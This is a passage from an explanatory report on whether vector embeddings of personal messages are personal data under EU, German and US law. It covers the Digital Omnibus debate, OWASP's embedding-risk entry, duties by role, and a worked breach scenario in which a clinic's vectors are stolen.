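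The law is less clear on illegal attacks. The Court has said that a method doesn't count if the law prohibits it and its use is therefore unlikely in practice. The EDPB accepts this as a starting point, but not where there is evidence of a concrete risk, such as weak security or earlier break-ins at similar organisations. It also says that if a holder protects data with proper security controls, only authorised users count as having access. The research institute could use this to argue that it need not consider thieves when assessing its vectors. However, the well-secured institute in the draft's own example still plans for a leak.

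A contract that forbids recipients to invert vectors helps little by itself, since the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. Holders should also reassess from time to time whether their vectors are anonymous, because attacks improve. A company that judged its vectors anonymous in 2022, when published attacks recovered mostly individual words, would have good reason to reassess them.

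Under this reading, the vector of an identifiable person's message is personal data for most organisations likely to hold it. The argument for anonymity is strongest when the recipient uses the vectors for its own purposes, has no access to the encoder, and the original texts contained no identifying details.

### German guidance on retrieval systems

In its October 2025 guidance on RAG systems, the Datenschutzkonferenz assumes that a vector database can contain personal data. In the guidance's main scenario, the database stores the text passages with their vectors, so the Datenschutzkonferenz doesn't have to decide whether a vector alone is personal data.

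Besides having a legal basis, an operator has to check whether embedding documents still serves the purpose for which it collected them, because embeddings let people search the documents by meaning. For example, if patients wrote to a clinic to get answers and the clinic later let its insurance department search all their messages for signs of depression, the clinic would find it hard to defend this as the same purpose.

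People keep their rights of access, correction and deletion over the reference documents and the vector database. The Datenschutzkonferenz expects operators to be able to meet such requests, in contrast to requests about data inside a language model, because each database entry has an address. In practice this takes some care:

- To answer an access request, the clinic should give Maria the text and explain that it also stores an embedding. The numbers alone would mean nothing to her.
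- To correct an error, the clinic has to change the text and embed it again, since nobody can edit one fact in a vector by hand.
- To delete an entry, the clinic has to make sure that the numbers are gone from the index file too.

Under the guidance, staff should also receive an access role that fits their task before they search, and operators should keep different customers' or departments' data separate. Operators should remove personal details that the system doesn't need before they split the documents into passages.

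The Datenschutzkonferenz's guidance lists membership inference and data poisoning (planting false or harmful documents) as attacks on the stored data, but not embedding inversion. An operator that treated the guidance as a complete list of threats would overlook the attack most specific to vectors. The omission doesn't remove the legal duty, because the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk whether or not a regulator has listed the attack.

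### The attempt to change the definition

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the summary in LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), information would no longer be personal data for an organisation that can't identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use. A recital added that passing the information to someone who can identify the person would make it personal data only for that recipient. The Commission would also have gained the power to specify when coded data falls outside the GDPR.

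Much of the Commission's text resembles the SRB judgment, but the two differ mainly on onward transfers. Suppose an analytics company receives vectors without names, can't invert them, and plans to sell them to a data broker who can. The vectors would be personal data only for the broker under the Commission's text, but for both under the EDPB draft, which cites the SRB judgment on this point.

In *Digital Omnibus*, a press release of 11 February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS strongly urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data, saying it went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept. They also objected to letting the Commission decide what stops being personal data, because that decision determines how far the law reaches.

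In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) defends the Commission, arguing that the law should ask whether the organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone, and that regulators shouldn't define the limits of their own jurisdiction. The second argument has some force, since the EDPB's guidance now settles much of what the legislation leaves open. As for the first, the judgment already lets a recipient claim that data is anonymous from its own perspective, so the proposal would have changed less than the dispute suggests for a company that doesn't share its vectors.

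Member state governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, dropped the new definition from their compromise text of 20 February, as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reported. In comments to the Council of the EU (2026) in March, Austria welcomed the decision to keep the old definition, but Sweden wanted to continue discussing a clearer one.

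Later drafts replaced it with a new Article 29a. It would move part of the existing test from the recitals into the binding text, according to the Council of the EU, and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when coding prevents others from identifying people. Barczentewicz says the opinion would be due 12 months after the law takes effect. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), added a paragraph on passing coded data to third parties who could identify the people in it.

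The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 and kept the current definition, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Final negotiations can begin only once Parliament agrees its own position, which White described on 22 October as still to come. Marina Kaljurand, one of the two members leading the file in Parliament, said in March that the Commission's definition would create more legal uncertainty, Newman (2026) reported in *EU's draft digital rules on personal data create uncertainty, lawmaker says*. Parliament's negotiators presented a first draft report in July and planned to work on amendments after the summer, according to Tar (2026) in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing definition applies, as interpreted in the SRB judgment.

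### United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the answer depends on the type of data and the state.

HIPAA, the federal law on health information, binds most clinics, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its privacy rule does not cover data de-identified in either of two ways. Under the first, called safe harbor, the clinic removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and all dates more precise than a year, and must not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. Under the second, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons.

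Embedding a message doesn't remove the name in it. The US Department of Health and Human Services, which administers the rule, says in its de-identification guidance that data containing parts or derivatives of the listed identifiers, such as patients' initials, doesn't meet safe harbor either. Morris and colleagues recovered names from embeddings of clinical notes, so a vector of the original message looks like such a derivative. The clinic could delete Maria's name and the word "March" before embedding the message, or ask an expert to assess the vectors. The expert would have to consider the published attacks and could hardly rely on the claim that vectors are unreadable.

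Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand geometry or face geometry. It also covers information based on these that a company uses to identify someone, however the company converts or stores it, and this includes face recognition templates. The company must get written consent before it collects the data and publish a schedule for deleting it. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

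Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, and X-rays, MRI scans and other images used for diagnosis. An embedding of a brain scan can identify a person much as a face template does, but the act probably doesn't protect it. HIPAA may protect it, depending on who holds it.

Since January 2025, California's consumer privacy law has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems that can output personal information. Embeddings aren't on this list, which isn't exhaustive, but a vector from which someone can recover a name has much in common with a compressed file. The law largely exempts patient data that HIPAA already covers, so this provision matters more for a health forum or a shopping site than for Maria's clinic.

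The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has warned that hashing doesn't make data anonymous. Hashing turns data such as an email address into a scrambled code that nobody can directly reverse. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, a 2024 post by FTC staff, explains that companies can still use the codes to recognise and track people. Anyone with a list of addresses can also hash each one and look for a match. Guessing works on embeddings too, and more easily, because a near miss produces a vector close to the target, while similar inputs produce unrelated hashes. The post isn't a binding rule, but the FTC has brought cases against companies whose privacy promises didn't match what they did with hashed data. A vendor that tells customers its vectors are anonymous takes a similar risk.

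### OWASP's entry on vectors and embeddings

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" as the eighth entry in the 2025 edition of its top ten for applications built on language models. The entry is written for RAG systems and describes five risks:

- Poor access controls let people retrieve embeddings that contain sensitive information.
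- In a database that several customers share, one customer's data can appear in another's results. Sources that contradict each other can also produce wrong answers.
- Attackers can invert embeddings and recover much of the source text.
- Insiders or outsiders can poison the data.
- Retrieval can change how the language model behaves, for instance by making it more factual but less empathetic.

OWASP recommends permission-aware access controls, strict separation of data in the database, checks on where documents come from, reviews of combined data from different sources, and permanent logs of retrieval. Most of these measures address who can use the search and what goes into the database. None makes a stolen vector harder to invert, so a developer could follow the whole entry and still store plain vectors whose theft would expose patients.

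OWASP's list is not legally binding, but it can matter after a breach because the GDPR requires security that takes account of the state of the art. A company that ignored a well-known public warning about embedding inversion would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

### Duties by role

Three kinds of organisation usually share responsibility. The encoder provider runs the embedding API. The application developer builds the search system. The data custodian, such as a clinic, decides what the data are for and is the controller under the GDPR.

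| Role | Binding law | Regulators' guidance | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder provider | Process customers' data only on their instructions, secure it, and tell them about breaches without undue delay (GDPR). Sign a business associate agreement before handling patient data for a US clinic (HIPAA) | Check whether people could extract personal data from a model trained on it | Publish retention periods and the results of inversion tests |
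| Application developer | The same duties, if it hosts or can access customers' data | Separate customers, assign roles, and remove unneeded personal details before embedding | Check permissions before the search, don't return vectors or exact scores, and follow OWASP's entry |
| Data custodian | Have a legal basis, tell people who receives their data, answer requests, assess the risks of large-scale use of health data, and report breaches | Document any claim of anonymity, repeat the test, and don't call vectors anonymous if people are identifiable | Give vectors the same access controls and deletion dates as the text, and record which encoder made them |

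A developer that only sells software for a clinic to run itself, and never handles the data, has few direct duties under the GDPR. But the clinic must choose a system that lets it comply, so it needs software that can delete a vector completely and show who searched for what.

A provider can also have more than one role. An encoder provider that embeds Maria's message for the clinic is a processor. If it used the message to improve its own models, it would be deciding for itself why the data is processed, and would need its own legal basis. The clinic should therefore check the contract as well as the security documentation.

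US health law treats hosting companies much as the EDPB does. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, a cloud company that stores a clinic's encrypted patient data is bound by HIPAA even if it doesn't have the decryption key. A company that stores readable vectors of patient data would struggle to argue that it is further removed from the data than that cloud company.

### A clinic's vectors are stolen without the texts

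Suppose an intruder copies 10,000 vectors of patient messages from the company that hosts the clinic's database. The texts are on another server and remain safe. The clinic made the vectors with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and the stolen files contain no names or patient numbers. Under the GDPR, the case would run roughly as follows:

1. The hosting company tells the clinic without undue delay. It can't wait until it knows whether anyone can read the vectors.
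2. The clinic treats the theft as a personal data breach. The vectors are personal data in its hands, whatever the thief can do with them.
3. The clinic has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put patients at risk. It can supply missing details later.
4. If the risk to patients is likely to be high, the clinic also has to tell them without undue delay. It can skip this if it had made the data unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encryption.
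5. It records the breach and its reasoning, even if it decides not to notify anyone.

The evidence is against any argument by the clinic's lawyers at step 3 that the vectors are unreadable, because the thief can query this encoder and Elaasar and Lopes have already inverted its vectors. Even an imperfect reconstruction can reveal a name and a diagnosis, so it would be hard to call a risk to patients unlikely.

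It is less clear whether the risk is high. Nobody has measured how many names and diagnoses an attacker could recover from real patient messages embedded with this model, and the clinic can't see what the thief does with the vectors. But the messages concern health, the patients can't change what they wrote, and the thief can keep the vectors until attacks improve, so telling the patients is the cautious choice. The exception for unintelligible data doesn't seem to cover unencrypted vectors, because their form doesn't depend on a secret key. It would apply if the clinic had encrypted them and the key hadn't leaked.

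The Digital Omnibus might change step 3. The Commission proposed raising the risk threshold for notifying the authority and extending the deadline, and the EDPB and EDPS supported both changes. The Commission's proposed definition of personal data, which was rejected, would have made no difference here because the clinic can identify its own patients.

For a US clinic, HIPAA presumes the theft is a reportable breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that someone compromised the information. The clinic has to consider how likely re-identification is, who gained access to the data, whether they actually acquired it, and what it has done to reduce the risk. It must notify patients within 60 days of discovering the breach, and must also notify the federal government within that time if the breach affects 500 or more people. These notification rules don't apply to data that the clinic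 has encrypted or destroyed by approved methods, but embedding isn't an approved method.

The clinic would have a stronger case for a lower risk if it had used a private encoder that the thief couldn't query, but it would have to keep checking that this remained true. The EDPB notes that a later security incident can reopen the question of whether people are identifiable, and therefore whether the breach must be reported. If a partner using the same encoder leaked enough text-embedding pairs for an attack like ALGEN a year later, the clinic would have to reassess the theft.
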